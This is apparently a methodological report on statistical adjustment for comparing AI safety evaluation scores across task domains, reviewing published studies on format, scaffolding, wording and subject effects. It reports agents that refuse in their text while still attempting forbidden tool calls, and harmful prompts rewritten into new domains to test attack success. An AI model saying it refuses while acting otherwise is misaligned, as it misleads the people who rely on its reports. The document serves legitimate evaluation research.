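Stabilised weights are the original weights multiplied by the domain's overall share of the items. In the running example that share is one half, so the weights of 5 and 1.25 become 2.5 and 0.625. They are convenient mainly because they add up to the number of items. A weighted average divides by the total weight, so a constant factor cancels, and both the gap and the effective sample size stay the same. Stabilising can help in analyses that use weighted totals directly, but here it doesn't reduce the influence of a few items with very large weights.

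Such items appear when one domain has very few items of some type. If the original example also included a third format, tasks with tools, with 98 items in cybersecurity and 2 in medicine, the propensity score for these tasks would be 0.98. Each of the two medical items would then get a weight of 1/0.02 = 50, and together they would make up a third of the medical result. Changing the label on one of them would move the medical rate by nearly 17 points. The effective sample size in medicine would be only 16, compared with 102 actual items.

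Trimming deals with this by discarding items whose score is close to 0 or 1. A cutoff that keeps only scores between 0.1 and 0.9 removes all the tool-using tasks and restores the original gap of −5. But the result describes only the other two formats, so calling it the gap between the domains would be misleading. The cutoff is also arbitrary, since a cutoff of 0.01 would have kept every item.

Li and colleagues used survey data on medical spending in the United States in 2009 to show how much the cutoff can matter. Their comparison closely parallels one between domains because researchers can't assign a person's ethnicity, just as they can't assign an item's domain. They adjusted for 29 features of health and background. With all respondents included, IPW put average spending by White adults $512 above that of Hispanic adults. Discarding people with scores outside 0.01 to 0.99 changed the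 difference to $446. Narrowing the range to 0.05 to 0.95 gave $1,247, and narrowing it further to 0.1 to 0.9 gave $1,166.

Overlap weights avoid the cutoff. Each unit's weight is the probability that it would belong to the other group, so it lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks smoothly for units without counterparts in that group. In the example with three formats, each medical tool-using task gets a weight of 0.98, while an open-ended medical item gets 0.8 and a multiple-choice one 0.2. Each tool-using task then accounts for about 3% of the medical result instead of 17%, and the effective sample size returns to 64.

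This problem occurred in the comparison of White and Asian adults in the same survey. One woman among the 1,522 Asian respondents had a body mass index of 55.4, more typical of the White sample's upper tail, and IPW gave her 32% of the total Asian weight. Weighting made the groups less alike, leaving their average body mass indexes more than 74 standard errors apart. IPW estimated a spending gap of $2,458, compared with $1,302 using overlap weights. Without a balance check, an analyst would have had no warning that the IPW estimate was unreliable.

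The choice of weights matters less when the groups have more in common. Li and colleagues also reanalysed data on 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had a catheter placed in the heart. With IPW, estimated 30-day survival was 5.9 percentage points lower for patients who had the procedure (standard error 2.5 points), and with overlap weights it was 6.5 points lower (standard error 1.3 points).

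In general, overlap weights give the smallest variance of any balancing weights in large samples if outcomes are equally variable throughout. When the propensity scores come from a logistic regression, overlap weights also make the weighted average of every feature in the model exactly equal across the two groups. Neither property ensures that the overlap group is worth studying. For a medical treatment, the group has a natural meaning because it consists of patients whom doctors might reasonably treat either way. For two safety tests, it consists of the kinds of items that both teams happened to write, which may not resemble any user's requests.

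### Stratification, matching and regression

Stratification is the simplest alternative. The evaluator calculates the gap within each format, then averages the gaps, weighting each by its format's share of the target mix. In the running example this gives −5 points, as IPW does, and readers can see the gap for each format. With many features, the evaluator can sort the items into bands of similar propensity scores and compare within each band.

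The method assumes that items within a stratum are alike in everything that matters. This assumption fails when the strata are wide. If "long" means over 500 tokens, long medical prompts may average 700 tokens and long coding prompts 15,000, so the comparison within the stratum still mixes length with domain. Narrower strata reduce the problem, but if they are too narrow, some will contain items from only one domain, leaving nothing to compare.

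In matching, the evaluator pairs each item with a similar one from the other domain and drops the rest. The invented tests allow 20 multiple-choice pairs and 20 open-ended pairs, which leaves out 120 of the 200 items. The expected gap is still −5, but its standard error rises from 7.1 to about 9 points. Matching each rare item with several common ones would recover some of the lost precision. Matching is appealing because a human can read the pairs and judge whether they are comparable, which no one can do with a column of weights. The result applies only to the matched items, and if there are many features, the paired items may not be very similar.

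Li and colleagues propose matching first, then applying overlap weights to the matched sample. They tested this on simulated outcomes for the catheter patients, where they knew the true effect. Trimmed weighting missed the true effect by 1.10 percentage points on average, matching alone by 1.44, and the combination by 0.81. The simulation made the outcome a linear function of the features, which favours any method that equalises their averages, so the ranking may not carry over to safety labels.

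Regression models the outcome instead of the domain. In its simplest form,

safe-response rate = a + b × (item is about cybersecurity) + c × (item is open-ended).

The equation fits the original invented data perfectly, with a = 70%, b = −5 points and c = +20 points. The coefficient b is the adjusted gap, which the equation assumes is the same in both formats. If the gap differs between formats, least squares still returns a single number. Li and colleagues show that this number is the average gap under overlap weights when the regression has a separate term for each combination of features. A researcher who runs the regression on the modified example with 1,000 cybersecurity items would therefore report −2.5 points, perhaps without realising that the software had set the target mix to 75% multiple choice.

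Many analysts prefer to model yes-or-no outcomes with logistic regression, which works with odds. A gap that is constant in percentage points is not constant in odds. In the original example, the odds of a safe response in cybersecurity are 0.80 times those in medicine on multiple-choice items and 0.63 times on open-ended items, so a logistic model needs an extra term for the combination of domain and format to reproduce the table. To express the gap in percentage points, the analyst uses the model to predict the probability of a safe response to each item in the target mix, first as if the item were medical and then as if it were about cybersecurity, and subtracts one average from the other.

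Those predictions can be badly wrong. If medical prompts run from 20 to 200 tokens and coding prompts from 2,000 to 20,000, a regression on length will still predict the safe-response rate for a medical question of 10,000 tokens. It does this by extending a line far past the longest medical prompt, and the data can't show whether the relationship stays linear that far out. IPW would reveal the problem through extreme weights and poor balance, but the regression output would look normal.

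### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimators combine a model of the outcome with a model of the propensity score, and give the right answer in large samples if either of them is correct. For cybersecurity, the estimated rate is

(1/n) Σ [ m(xᵢ) + Zᵢ (Yᵢ − m(xᵢ)) / e(xᵢ) ],

where the sum runs over all n items from both tests. Yᵢ is 1 for a safe response, Zᵢ is 1 for a cybersecurity item and 0 for a medical one, and m(x) is the rate that the outcome model predicts for a cybersecurity item with features x. The first term predicts a rate for every item. The second uses the weighted prediction errors on the real cybersecurity items to correct it.

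The invented example shows that the estimate can still be correct when one of the two models is wrong. Suppose the propensity model is right, but the outcome model leaves out format and predicts 81% everywhere. The weighted number of safe responses is 150, and the outcome model predicts 0.81 × 200 = 162, so the correction is −12/200, or −6 points. The estimate is 81 − 6 = 75%, which is correct. Now suppose instead that the outcome model is right (65% and 85%) and the propensity model wrongly gives every item a score of 0.5. The prediction errors add up to zero within each format, so the correction is zero despite the wrong weights, and the estimate is the average prediction, again 75%. If both models leave out format, the estimate is 81%, the raw rate.

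The guarantee covers mistakes in a model's form, such as a missing interaction, but not an unrecorded confounder, which both models would miss, or a kind of item that exists in only one domain. It is also of little help when both models are slightly wrong, as they usually are.

Frauen and colleagues recommend a related method for language-model evaluation called double machine learning. Flexible models first predict both the outcome and the group from the features, and the analyst then estimates the effect from the variation those predictions leave unexplained. This suits long lists of features whose influence nobody can write as an equation. When the groups are task domains, the danger is again that a model identifies the subject. A flexible model given the prompts would predict the domain almost perfectly, leaving hardly any unexplained variation from which to estimate a gap.

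### When the domains do not overlap

Suppose a test has 100 medical items, all multiple choice, and 100 cybersecurity items, all tasks with tools. The model responds safely to 70% of the medical items and 85% of the cybersecurity items, a raw gap of 15 points. To compare the domains at an even mix of formats, the evaluator needs the model's rates on medical tasks with tools and on multiple-choice cybersecurity items, but the test contains neither. The comparison requires each domain to include both formats, a condition statisticians call overlap, or positivity. Reweighting cannot supply the missing rates because it only changes how much existing items count.

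With no further assumptions, each missing rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. The medical rate at an even mix then lies between 35% and 85%, and the cybersecurity rate between 42.5% and 92.5%. The cybersecurity rate could therefore be anywhere from 42.5 points below the medical rate to 57.5 points above it. More items of the same two kinds would not narrow that range.

Software may not report the failure. A logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients, which is a common default, might return scores of 0.02 and 0.98 instead of 0 and 1. Every item then gets a weight of about 1.02, and the program reports an adjusted gap of 15 points, the same as the raw gap. Because the weights are all equal, the effective sample size is the full 100 in each domain. Only the balance check reveals the problem, by showing that after weighting, one test is still entirely multiple choice and the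 other has no multiple-choice items.

The alternatives to weighting do no better. Stratification fails because no stratum contains both domains, and matching fails because no item has a partner of the same format in the other domain. In a regression, the columns for domain and format are identical, so the program must drop one of them, and the remaining coefficient of 15 points could reflect the domain, the format or both. A doubly robust estimator would need at least one of its models to be correct for combinations of domain and format that have no items.

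The evaluator's options depend on why the items are missing. If medical tasks with tools are missing only because nobody thought of writing them, the evaluator can have them written. Forty would be enough to estimate the missing rate to within about 11 points if it were near 85%. If the combination makes no sense in practice, such as a patient's question that comes with 20,000 tokens of source code, it is better to drop it from the target and say so. A third option is to use the effect of format measured in an experiment in another domain, assuming that the effect is similar here. The report would then have to state that the adjusted gap depends on that assumption.

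### Weighting in published evaluations of models

The survey of causal methods by Frauen and colleagues covers routing, model ranking, biased judges and annotation design, but includes no example of weighting safety items to compare subject areas. Such work may exist outside the survey. The closest detailed evidence on how weighting behaves with language models comes from a different problem.

Landesberg and Narayan wanted to estimate the quality of one model's responses from a log of another's. They took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models, and collected responses from five set-ups. The log came from the first, a base version of Llama 3.3. The others were a copy of the base with a different random seed, the same model with another instruction, a larger model, and a version told to be unhelpful. They weighted each logged response by the probability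 that the set-up being evaluated would have written it, divided by the probability that the base would. They used GPT-5's scores as the ground truth, so the study measures agreement with a strong model rather than with people.

A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its hundreds of tokens, so small differences multiply. The raw weights ranged from 10⁻¹³⁰ to 10². For the three set-ups that actually differed from the base, the effective sample size was below 1% of the log. Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights by making them depend on the score a cheap judge gave each response. (They call this weight stabilisation, but it is unrelated to the stabilised weights described above.) This raised the effective sample size above 80% for every set-up, but the weighted estimates ranked only 47% of the pairs of set-ups correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

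Their explanation is poor coverage. Only 19% to 49% of the logged responses were of a kind typical for the three different set-ups, and weighting cannot supply typical responses that were never logged. Inaccurate probabilities also contributed. Before smoothing, the copy of the base model had an effective sample size of 26%, when it should have had nearly 100%. The study cannot fully separate the two causes, although coverage also collapsed as responses grew longer in a simulation with exact probabilities. The poor ranking may have a further cause. An effective sample size of 95% means that the weights differ from their average by only about 22%, so each estimate must lie close to the plain average of the base model's own responses, whichever set-up it is supposed to describe.

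Running each set-up afresh and correcting the cheap judge's scores against a sample of the GPT-5 scores ordered 94.4% of pairs correctly. Adding the weighted log in a doubly robust estimator did not improve this (94.1%). For domain comparisons, the equivalent of running the model afresh is writing the missing items.

The study's numbers do not carry over directly, because weights built from a handful of features such as format and length will never span 130 orders of magnitude. But even the invented tests that shared no format would have met the study's suggested minimum, an effective sample size of 30% of the data. Effective sample size is therefore useful as a warning when it is low, but a high value gives little reassurance.

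Length control in preference leaderboards is another form of adjustment, done by regression. These leaderboards rank models by asking people or a model judge which of two answers is better, and people and model judges both tend to favour longer answers. A length-controlled ranking adds the difference in length to the regression that turns votes into scores, then reports the scores expected if the answers were equally long. Style control does the same for features such as headings and lists. Like any adjustment for response length, length control could hide differences in refusal rates in a safety comparison.

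Landesberg and Narayan avoid much of this difficulty by letting the correction of the cheap judge's scores depend on response length. The correction removes any credit the judge gives long answers beyond what GPT-5 would give, but keeps differences between long and short answers that also appear in GPT-5's scores. For freshly generated responses, this raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 91.8% to 94.4%, though the typical error in the estimated quality of each set-up grew slightly, from 0.022 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. A similar correction could help when open-ended items in one domain draw longer answers than those in another, provided that trusted labels exist for a sample of responses in both.

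## Experiments that change one feature of an evaluation

If a medical test contains no open-ended questions, weighting cannot show how a model would have answered them. An evaluator can find out by rewriting the existing questions as open-ended ones and giving them to the model. When the same questions appear in both formats, a gap between the scores cannot come from one format having harder questions or a different subject, so the analysis needs no propensity scores or weights to correct for those differences.

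In the invented example, open-ended items raise the safe-response rate by 20 points in both domains. Experiments with real models have found effects that large and also some in the opposite direction.

### The same question with and without answer options

Wang, Teng and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of this kind for safety in *Fake Alignment*. They gave 14 widely used models safety questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form and found a substantial difference in performance between the two. They argue that a model learns what a safe answer to an open-ended question looks like but cannot apply this to other kinds of test, and they call the result fake alignment. Whether the open-ended result is misleading, as this name suggests, depends on how the model is used. A model that fails only the multiple-choice version may still be safe for someone who types open-ended questions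 into a chatbot.

Answer options can also make a test easier. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* (2026) compares 27 models on 15 question-answering benchmarks, both with the options shown before the models began to reason and with no options at all. Models trained to reason at length were especially good at using the options, for instance by working backwards from them or eliminating unlikely ones, and sometimes scored much higher than on the open-ended versions. Making the wrong options harder did not reliably remove the advantage. These benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning rather than safety, so options might help a model more with the question about the feverish baby than with a request it should refuse.

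*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found effects in both directions within one experiment. Five models answered 220 questions from five benchmarks, each in a multiple-choice and an open-ended version. They answered each version twice, once through a single direct call and once through three calls that each received the whole question and a fourth that combined the answers. This produced 4,400 responses. The paper's October 2026 version replaces the figures published in March.

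| Benchmark | Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Open-ended minus multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated opinion) | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| BBQ (social bias) | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
| Facts about AI systems | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 points |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

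The percentages are shares of safe answers for sycophancy and BBQ and shares of correct answers for the rest. Because of rounding, the BBQ gap differs by 0.1 from the difference between the two displayed rates. The number of calls hardly mattered overall. Under both call conditions, the models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 in multiple choice. In open-ended form, they gave 843 out of 1,100 under one condition and 837 under the other.

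Gringras suggests that multiple choice lowers the sycophancy score because it shows the model the flattering answer, whereas otherwise the model has to write its own. On MMLU, recognising a correct answer may be easier than recalling it. However, part of the MMLU gap comes from three of the 50 questions, whose wording made sense only with the options present. Without those three, the advantage of multiple choice in direct calls fell from 8.8 to 6.0 points. For facts about AI, there were only ten questions, and the 95% interval of −16 to +15 points is too wide to show that format made no difference.

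### A format gap includes the scoring

In Gringras's experiment, the two formats differed in how responses were scored as well as in whether the models were given options. A program read the chosen letter from each multiple-choice response and compared it with a key, while a language model judged the open-ended responses, using different instructions for each benchmark. Each gap in the table therefore reflects changes in both what the models wrote and how their answers were scored. Gringras acknowledges this and attributes the gaps to the whole testing protocol rather than to any change in the models' underlying safety.

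Each of the 60 bias questions gives a short passage about two people and asks something about them. For 32 questions, the correct answer is that the passage does not say. The passage contains the answer to the other 28, and on those the format gap was 8.2 points, larger than the overall gap. One possible explanation is that the judge accepts cautious answers where the multiple-choice key requires a definite one. A language model audited 30 open-ended responses and found no lenient judgments, but the sample is small, and a blinded human check would be more convincing.

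To separate the two causes, an evaluator could have a program replace the letter a model picks, such as B, with the text of that option and pass the text to the judge that scores the open-ended responses. Any remaining gap would come from the models' answers or from the judge treating short answers differently from long ones.

The scoring rule can even determine whether a change makes a model look safer or less safe. In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise harmful prompts from several datasets instead of responding to them. On 939 requests from Do-Not-Answer, Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell from 74.9% to 41.0%, so it looked less safe. On 200 requests from HarmBench, the attack success rate against the same model fell from 89.0% to 13.0%, so it looked much safer. Gugg and colleagues interpret the first kind of result as a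 blind spot in ordinary safety tests, but the scoring may account for much of it. A one-sentence summary of a request for bomb-making instructions counts against the model on Do-Not-Answer because it is not a refusal, and in the model's favour on HarmBench because it contains no instructions.

### Why one format correction cannot serve every domain

Suppose a medical test has only multiple-choice questions and 80% of responses are safe, while a cybersecurity test has only open-ended questions and 85% are safe. An evaluator might take a format effect from Gringras's table and add it to the medical score to compare the two domains in open-ended form.

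| Format effect borrowed from | Estimated medical rate, open-ended | Cybersecurity minus medicine |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ (+4.8) | 84.8% | +0.2 points |
| Sycophancy (+19.6) | 99.6% | −14.6 points |
| MMLU (−9.2) | 70.8% | +14.2 points |

The adjusted gap can be nearly zero or about 14 points in either direction, depending on which benchmark medical safety questions most resemble. Medical questions test knowledge, as MMLU does, but those in which a patient states a wrong belief also test sycophancy. To know which adjustment is right, the evaluator would have to measure the format effect directly on medical questions.

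This conclusion is partly an extrapolation, because Gringras's benchmarks differ in the behaviour they test rather than in subject area. A format effect could be the same for medicine and cybersecurity when both tests measure the same behaviour, such as refusal, but the experiment gives no reason to assume so.

The correction also depends on the model. On the sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 gave the safe answer 57.1% of the time in multiple choice and 60.0% in open-ended form, a gain of 2.9 points. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 42.1% to 75.0%, a gain of 32.9 points. GPT-5.2 therefore leads by 15 points in multiple choice but trails by 15 in open-ended form. An average correction of 19.6 points would be 16.7 points too large for GPT-5.2 and 13.3 points too small for Claude Opus 4.6.

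### Software that changes the format unnoticed

Many products run a model inside a scaffold, which is software that calls the model several times, gives it tools or splits up its work. Coding tests often include a scaffold, while a medical test may be plain question and answer, so the scaffold can confound a comparison between domains.

Gringras's main study holds the questions fixed and changes the scaffold. Six models from early 2026 answered questions from four benchmarks: BBQ, TruthfulQA, the sycophancy set, and a set of 500 harmful and harmless requests that tests whether models refuse only the harmful ones. Each model received each question directly and through three scaffolds. In the first, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools. The second adds a critic, which is another call to the same model to review the draft answer. In the third, map-reduce, the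 model splits the question into parts and answers each in a separate call, and the results are then combined. After exclusions, the study has 60,112 scored responses.

In the pooled results, the models gave safe responses 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with a critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. The ReAct and critic scaffolds stayed within the 2-point margin that Gringras had preregistered for practical equivalence. Map-reduce lowered the rate by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1).

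The loss came largely from a hidden change of format. The calls that answered the separate parts almost never received the answer options, although the final call did. In a recorded sample, text that looked like answer options appeared in the input to half of the 150 splitting steps, but in only 8 of the 423 calls that handled the parts. When Gringras put the options back into those calls for 200 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 91% of the loss, DeepSeek V3.2 66%, Mistral Large 2 63% and GPT-5.2 40%, but Llama 4 recovered none. The new prompts also included an instruction to consider the options, which may explain part of the recovery. Extra reasoning is unlikely to explain the loss. On a similar set of 200 questions, prompting five models to reason first changed their scores by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by between 5.5 and 30 points.

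Some effects cancel out in the pooled figures. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average by 0.4 points, but it lowered the safe rate of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. On the bias questions, the critic made models more cautious. They gave the right answer slightly more often when the passage did not contain the information (98.6%, up from 96.8%) and much less often when it did (67.9%, down from 84.9%). Whether that makes a model safer depends on how one counts a "cannot tell" answer when the passage contains the information.

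A study designed to test every combination of conditions can still end up with some missing. An older Gemini model had answered 2,000 of the sycophancy questions intended for Gemini 3 Pro, so Gringras excluded those responses. Gemini's direct score of 89.6% therefore covers three benchmarks, while the 85.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 covers four, including the hardest, so the difference does not show that Gemini is safer.

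Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, which is a possible conflict of interest. Leaving that model out reduces the map-reduce effect to 5.6 points, which is still large. Gringras asks for an independent replication with software built another way.

### Changes in wording

Wording is harder to isolate than format, because a paraphrase can change tone, detail and length all at once. If the original prompt is public, a model may have been trained on it, so a paraphrase may also be less familiar to the model. An evaluator who wants to measure the effect of wording should therefore write several new versions and compare them with each other. Each version should also be run several times, because answers can vary even when the prompt stays the same, and that variation can be mistaken for sensitivity to wording.

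Gringras ran an experiment that kept the number of model calls the same and changed only the instructions for reviewing an answer, from a neutral pass to an aggressive search for bias. Six models answered 300 of the bias questions under each of four strengths of wording. The strongest wording lowered accuracy for every model, by 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22 points for Mistral Large 2. A model told to look for bias may answer "cannot be determined" even when the passage plainly gives the answer. In a parallel experiment, instructions to look for misconceptions raised scores on TruthfulQA. Gringras presents both results as descriptive and did not apply the statistical tests planned for them. Still, telling a model to be careful can evidently raise its score on one safety benchmark and lower it on another.

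*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) studied wording in six subject areas: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, human resources, law and computer infrastructure. Six models acted as assistants with simulated tools, such as one for retrieving patient records. The main score is the share of interactions in which a model attempts no forbidden tool call, so it measures what the model does rather than what it writes.

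One experiment changed only a paragraph at the end of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. With a neutral paragraph, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls 31% of the time. A paragraph about checking authorisation raised this to 73%, and one encouraging tool use lowered it to 16%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate changed less, rising from 80% to 95% with the authorisation paragraph and falling to 74% with the tool-use paragraph. Oddly, encouraging tool use raised DeepSeek V3.2's rate from 21% to 50%, mainly because the model made about half as many tool calls. If a medical test and a security test use different system prompts, the prompts alone could change scores by more than most gaps between domains.

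A second experiment varied whether the request named the tool or dataset to use, as in "Query patient_records", or stated only the goal, such as collecting everything about the patients in a certain trial. For GPT-5.2, naming the tool increased forbidden calls by 21 to 29 points in pharmaceuticals, finance and infrastructure, and reduced them by 19 points in human resources. The other five models showed no significant overall effect.

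The same kind of rewording made GPT-5.2 look less safe in three domains and safer in a fourth. An average over the domains would hide this, and a correction estimated in finance would have the wrong sign in human resources. The exact sizes of these effects are less reliable, because each domain has only seven scenarios designed to provoke a forbidden call. Cartagena and Teixeira repeated each scenario under various conditions, but those repeats are not independent evidence. They also describe these breakdowns as exploratory, and with six models and six domains, a few striking differences would turn up by chance.

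Scores differed widely between domains. Under the neutral prompt, the six models avoided forbidden calls 56% of the time on average in human resources and 54% in law, but only 20% in education and 21% in infrastructure. Cartagena and Teixeira's figures show that the order of difficulty varied by model, although they write that it is the same for every model. GPT-5.2 did better in infrastructure (38%) than in finance (26%), while Grok 4.1 Fast did much worse in infrastructure (17%, its lowest score) than in finance (43%).

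Unlike the wording comparisons, these gaps between domains could be confounded, because each domain has its own tools, scenarios and rules. In four domains, any call to a tool that retrieves data counts as forbidden. In pharmaceuticals and infrastructure, the rule also depends on which data the model requested. A strict rule in education and a more selective one in pharmaceuticals could give two equally cautious responses different scores.

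Cartagena and Teixeira also scored the text of the models' responses in the same interactions. With the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in its text 266 times, and in 211 of those cases (79%) it also attempted a forbidden call. Scoring only the text would overstate the models' safety most in law. Even with the safety paragraph, the six models refused in text but attempted a forbidden call 219 times, and 108 of those cases were in law, although law accounted for only a sixth of the interactions.

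Among interactions with at least one tool call, the models' safe rates under the neutral prompt ranged only from 11% to 24%, compared with 21% to 80% overall. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude Sonnet 4.5's higher score mostly reflects reluctance to use tools. But declining to call a tool may be the safe response, and the restriction excludes those cases, which is the same kind of selection as scoring only the problems a model has solved.

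### Changes in length

A longer prompt usually contains more information, and often a harder task. One control in *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to isolating size. SecProbe tests capability by generating programs with security flaws for an AI agent to find and repair. With the kind of flaw and the type of software held fixed, making the program larger and more complex lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's repair rate by 8 points, with a reported uncertainty of about 3 points. A bigger program has more text to read and more places where a flaw could be, so the experiment shows the effect of realistic size rather than of length alone.

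Three versions of each item would separate the effect of length from the effect of relevant detail. The first is the original short prompt, the second adds irrelevant text, and the third adds the same amount of relevant text. In the item about the feverish baby, the second version might include a long leaflet about hospital parking, and the third the baby's medical history. If the safety score falls by the same amount in both, length is probably responsible. If it falls only in the third, the model is having trouble with the extra medical detail.

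The evaluator would then need to do the same for coding items, because the effect of length, like that of format, may vary between domains. In the earlier invented example, long prompts scored 10 points lower in both medicine and coding, and length accounted for 6 points of the 8-point gap between the domains. If an experiment showed that irrelevant text lowered scores by only 2 points, length alone would explain about 1 of those 6 points (0.6 × 2 = 1.2), and other differences between long and short prompts would explain the rest.

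### The same request in several domains

An experiment can also change the subject of a request, within limits. Gugg and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts for finance, social media, sports and chemical engineering, with instructions to keep the malicious intent but adapt the vocabulary and context. A second model, Claude 3 Haiku, rated the results from 1 to 5 on criteria such as whether they kept the intent and sounded natural. Average ratings for overall quality were between 3.5 and 4.6, depending on the dataset and setting.

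Five older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, then responded to the rewritten prompts. The table compares two of the settings.

| Model | HarmBench, social media | HarmBench, chemical engineering | Do-Not-Answer, social media | Do-Not-Answer, chemical engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.5% | 18.0% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31.0% | 46.0% | 9.4% | 11.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.0% | 81.9% | 28.0% | 25.0% |
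| Qwen2 7B | 9.5% | 25.0% | 2.7% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 15.0% | 40.5% | 3.7% | 8.6% |

The HarmBench columns show the share of attacks that succeeded, and the Do-Not-Answer columns show the share of requests that the model did not refuse. On HarmBench, every model did 12 to 26 percentage points worse in chemical engineering. On Do-Not-Answer, results in chemical engineering ranged from 3 points better to 5 points worse.

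The HarmBench result looks like a real effect of subject, since the requests started out the same and the direction holds for all five models, but there are two other possible explanations. Moving a request into chemical engineering may have made it more dangerous or more technical, which an average quality rating would not reveal. The automatic classifiers may also respond to vocabulary. Gugg and colleagues suspect this because, on another set of prompts, the software flagged toxic content less often in all four settings. When they ran four classifiers on every response, most pairs agreed only slightly better than chance. The finance results are also hard to interpret. Mistral's rate on HarmBench drops from 89.0% to 15.2% in the detailed figures, but the text lists social media as the only setting with a significant overall change on that dataset.

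A stronger design would start with a template instead of a finished prompt. The template would fix the request's structure, its length and the user's stated reason, and writers would fill in content from each domain. For example, the template might be "I am [a person] and want to get past [a safeguard] because [a reason]. How do I do it?"

| Domain | Person | Safeguard | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
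| Medicine | A patient's daughter | The dose limit on a pain-relief pump | Her mother is still in pain |
| Cybersecurity | The owner of a website | The limit on login attempts | He wants to test his own site |
| Coding | A programmer | The rule that a colleague must review new code | A deadline is close |

Each request then appears in all three formats (with answer options, as an open question, and as a task with tools), so every domain has the same mix of formats. The same scoring rule applies to every response, such as whether it gives usable steps for defeating the safeguard. With 100 templates, three domains and three formats, the test has 900 items, and every model answers all of them.

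For a given format f, the gap between cybersecurity and medicine is the average difference within templates,

gap(f) = (1/J) Σ [Y(j, cybersecurity, f) − Y(j, medicine, f)],

where the sum runs over the J templates, and Y is 1 for a safe response to template j and 0 otherwise. Comparing gap(f) across the formats shows whether the difference between domains depends on how the evaluator asks. If it does, the report should give the separate gaps.

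Pairing also improves precision. If the safe rate is about 80% in both domains, the gap between two independent sets of 100 items has a standard error of about 5.7 points. Suppose instead that the items are paired, and that responses to the two versions of a template have a correlation of 0.5 because some safeguards are easier to recognise as important than others. The standard error then falls to 4 points, the same as with two independent sets of 200 items.

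The design depends on the versions differing only in subject, so this needs to be checked. SecProbe shows one way to do so, although it varies difficulty rather than domain. Luo and colleagues created 30 sets of three repair tasks. Within each set, they kept the kind of flaw and the type of software the same and changed the settings to produce an easy, a medium and a hard version. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted each of the 90 tasks five times. It repaired 44.0% of the easy versions, 27.3% of the medium ones and 13.3% of the hard ones, so the settings worked on average. But only 22 of the 30 sets (73.3%) followed the intended order from easy to hard. Some of the exceptions are probably due to chance, since each task had only five attempts, but the averages alone would not have revealed them.

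Writers of domain templates, by contrast, want versions that do not differ in difficulty or severity. The pump request shows how hard this is. An overdose of pain relief can kill within hours, while unlimited login attempts put accounts at risk. A model that refuses only the pump request has responded to a difference in harm that the template did not hold fixed. Specialists from each field could rate how severe, plausible and technical each version is, and the writers could repair or drop unbalanced sets before testing any model. Dropping sets after seeing the results would let the evaluator choose the size of the gap between domains.

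None of the experiments described here has all the parts of this design. Gringras varied format but not subject. Gugg and colleagues varied subject but used one classifier for each dataset. Cartagena and Teixeira covered six domains and several wordings but used different scenarios in each domain.

### What rewritten items leave out

Using a template to control requests more tightly may make them less like what people actually ask. Patients' relatives rarely write the way website owners do, and a thirty-word coding request leaves out the long files and multi-step work that may cause many of the failures in practice. The model may also identify such an artificial request as a test and behave differently.

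Rewriting also restricts the range of items, because only some tasks can take every format. The broken MMLU questions were a mild case, but a repair task that involves many files has no sensible multiple-choice version. An experiment on convertible items measures the effect of format only for those items. If the items that can't be converted are also the riskiest, the measured effect will not apply to the items that matter most.

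## Observed differences between domains in published studies

Few experiments have changed the subject of a request while holding everything else fixed. Most published figures on differences between domains come from studies that use a separate set of prompts for each subject, give them all to the same models and compare the averages. Two of these studies found gaps of about 71 percentage points between their best and worst domains. Gaps that large are unlikely to be chance, but they could come from differences between the prompt sets.

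### Seven domains tested with one design

*Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) covers seven areas of wrongdoing, with 20 scenarios for each. Each scenario has two prompts, one asking the model to identify the harm and the other asking for help in committing it. Five open-weight models answered every prompt three times, giving 4,200 responses. A judge model rated the harmful guidance in each response from 1 to 5, and a response to a request for help counts as compliance if it scores at least 3.

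| Domain | Compliance (score of 3 or more) | 95% interval | Score of 4 or more | Lowest and highest sub-topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 10.0–20.0% | 1.7% | 3.3% and 46.7% |
| Corruption | 21.7% | 15.0–28.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% and 38.3% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 17.7–32.0% | 0.7% | 3.3% and 66.7% |
| Elections | 25.0% | 18.3–32.0% | 9.3% | 3.3% and 46.7% |
| Labour abuses | 49.7% | 41.0–58.3% | 5.7% | 0.0% and 84.4% |
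| Scientific fraud | 69.7% | 61.7–77.3% | 21.7% | 36.7% and 86.7% |
| Surveillance | 85.7% | 79.7–91.3% | 56.7% | 73.3% and 93.3% |

Every domain used the same models, the same number of scenarios, the same two kinds of prompt and the same judge, and no model had a system prompt. A different mix of models or formats therefore cannot explain the gaps between domains.

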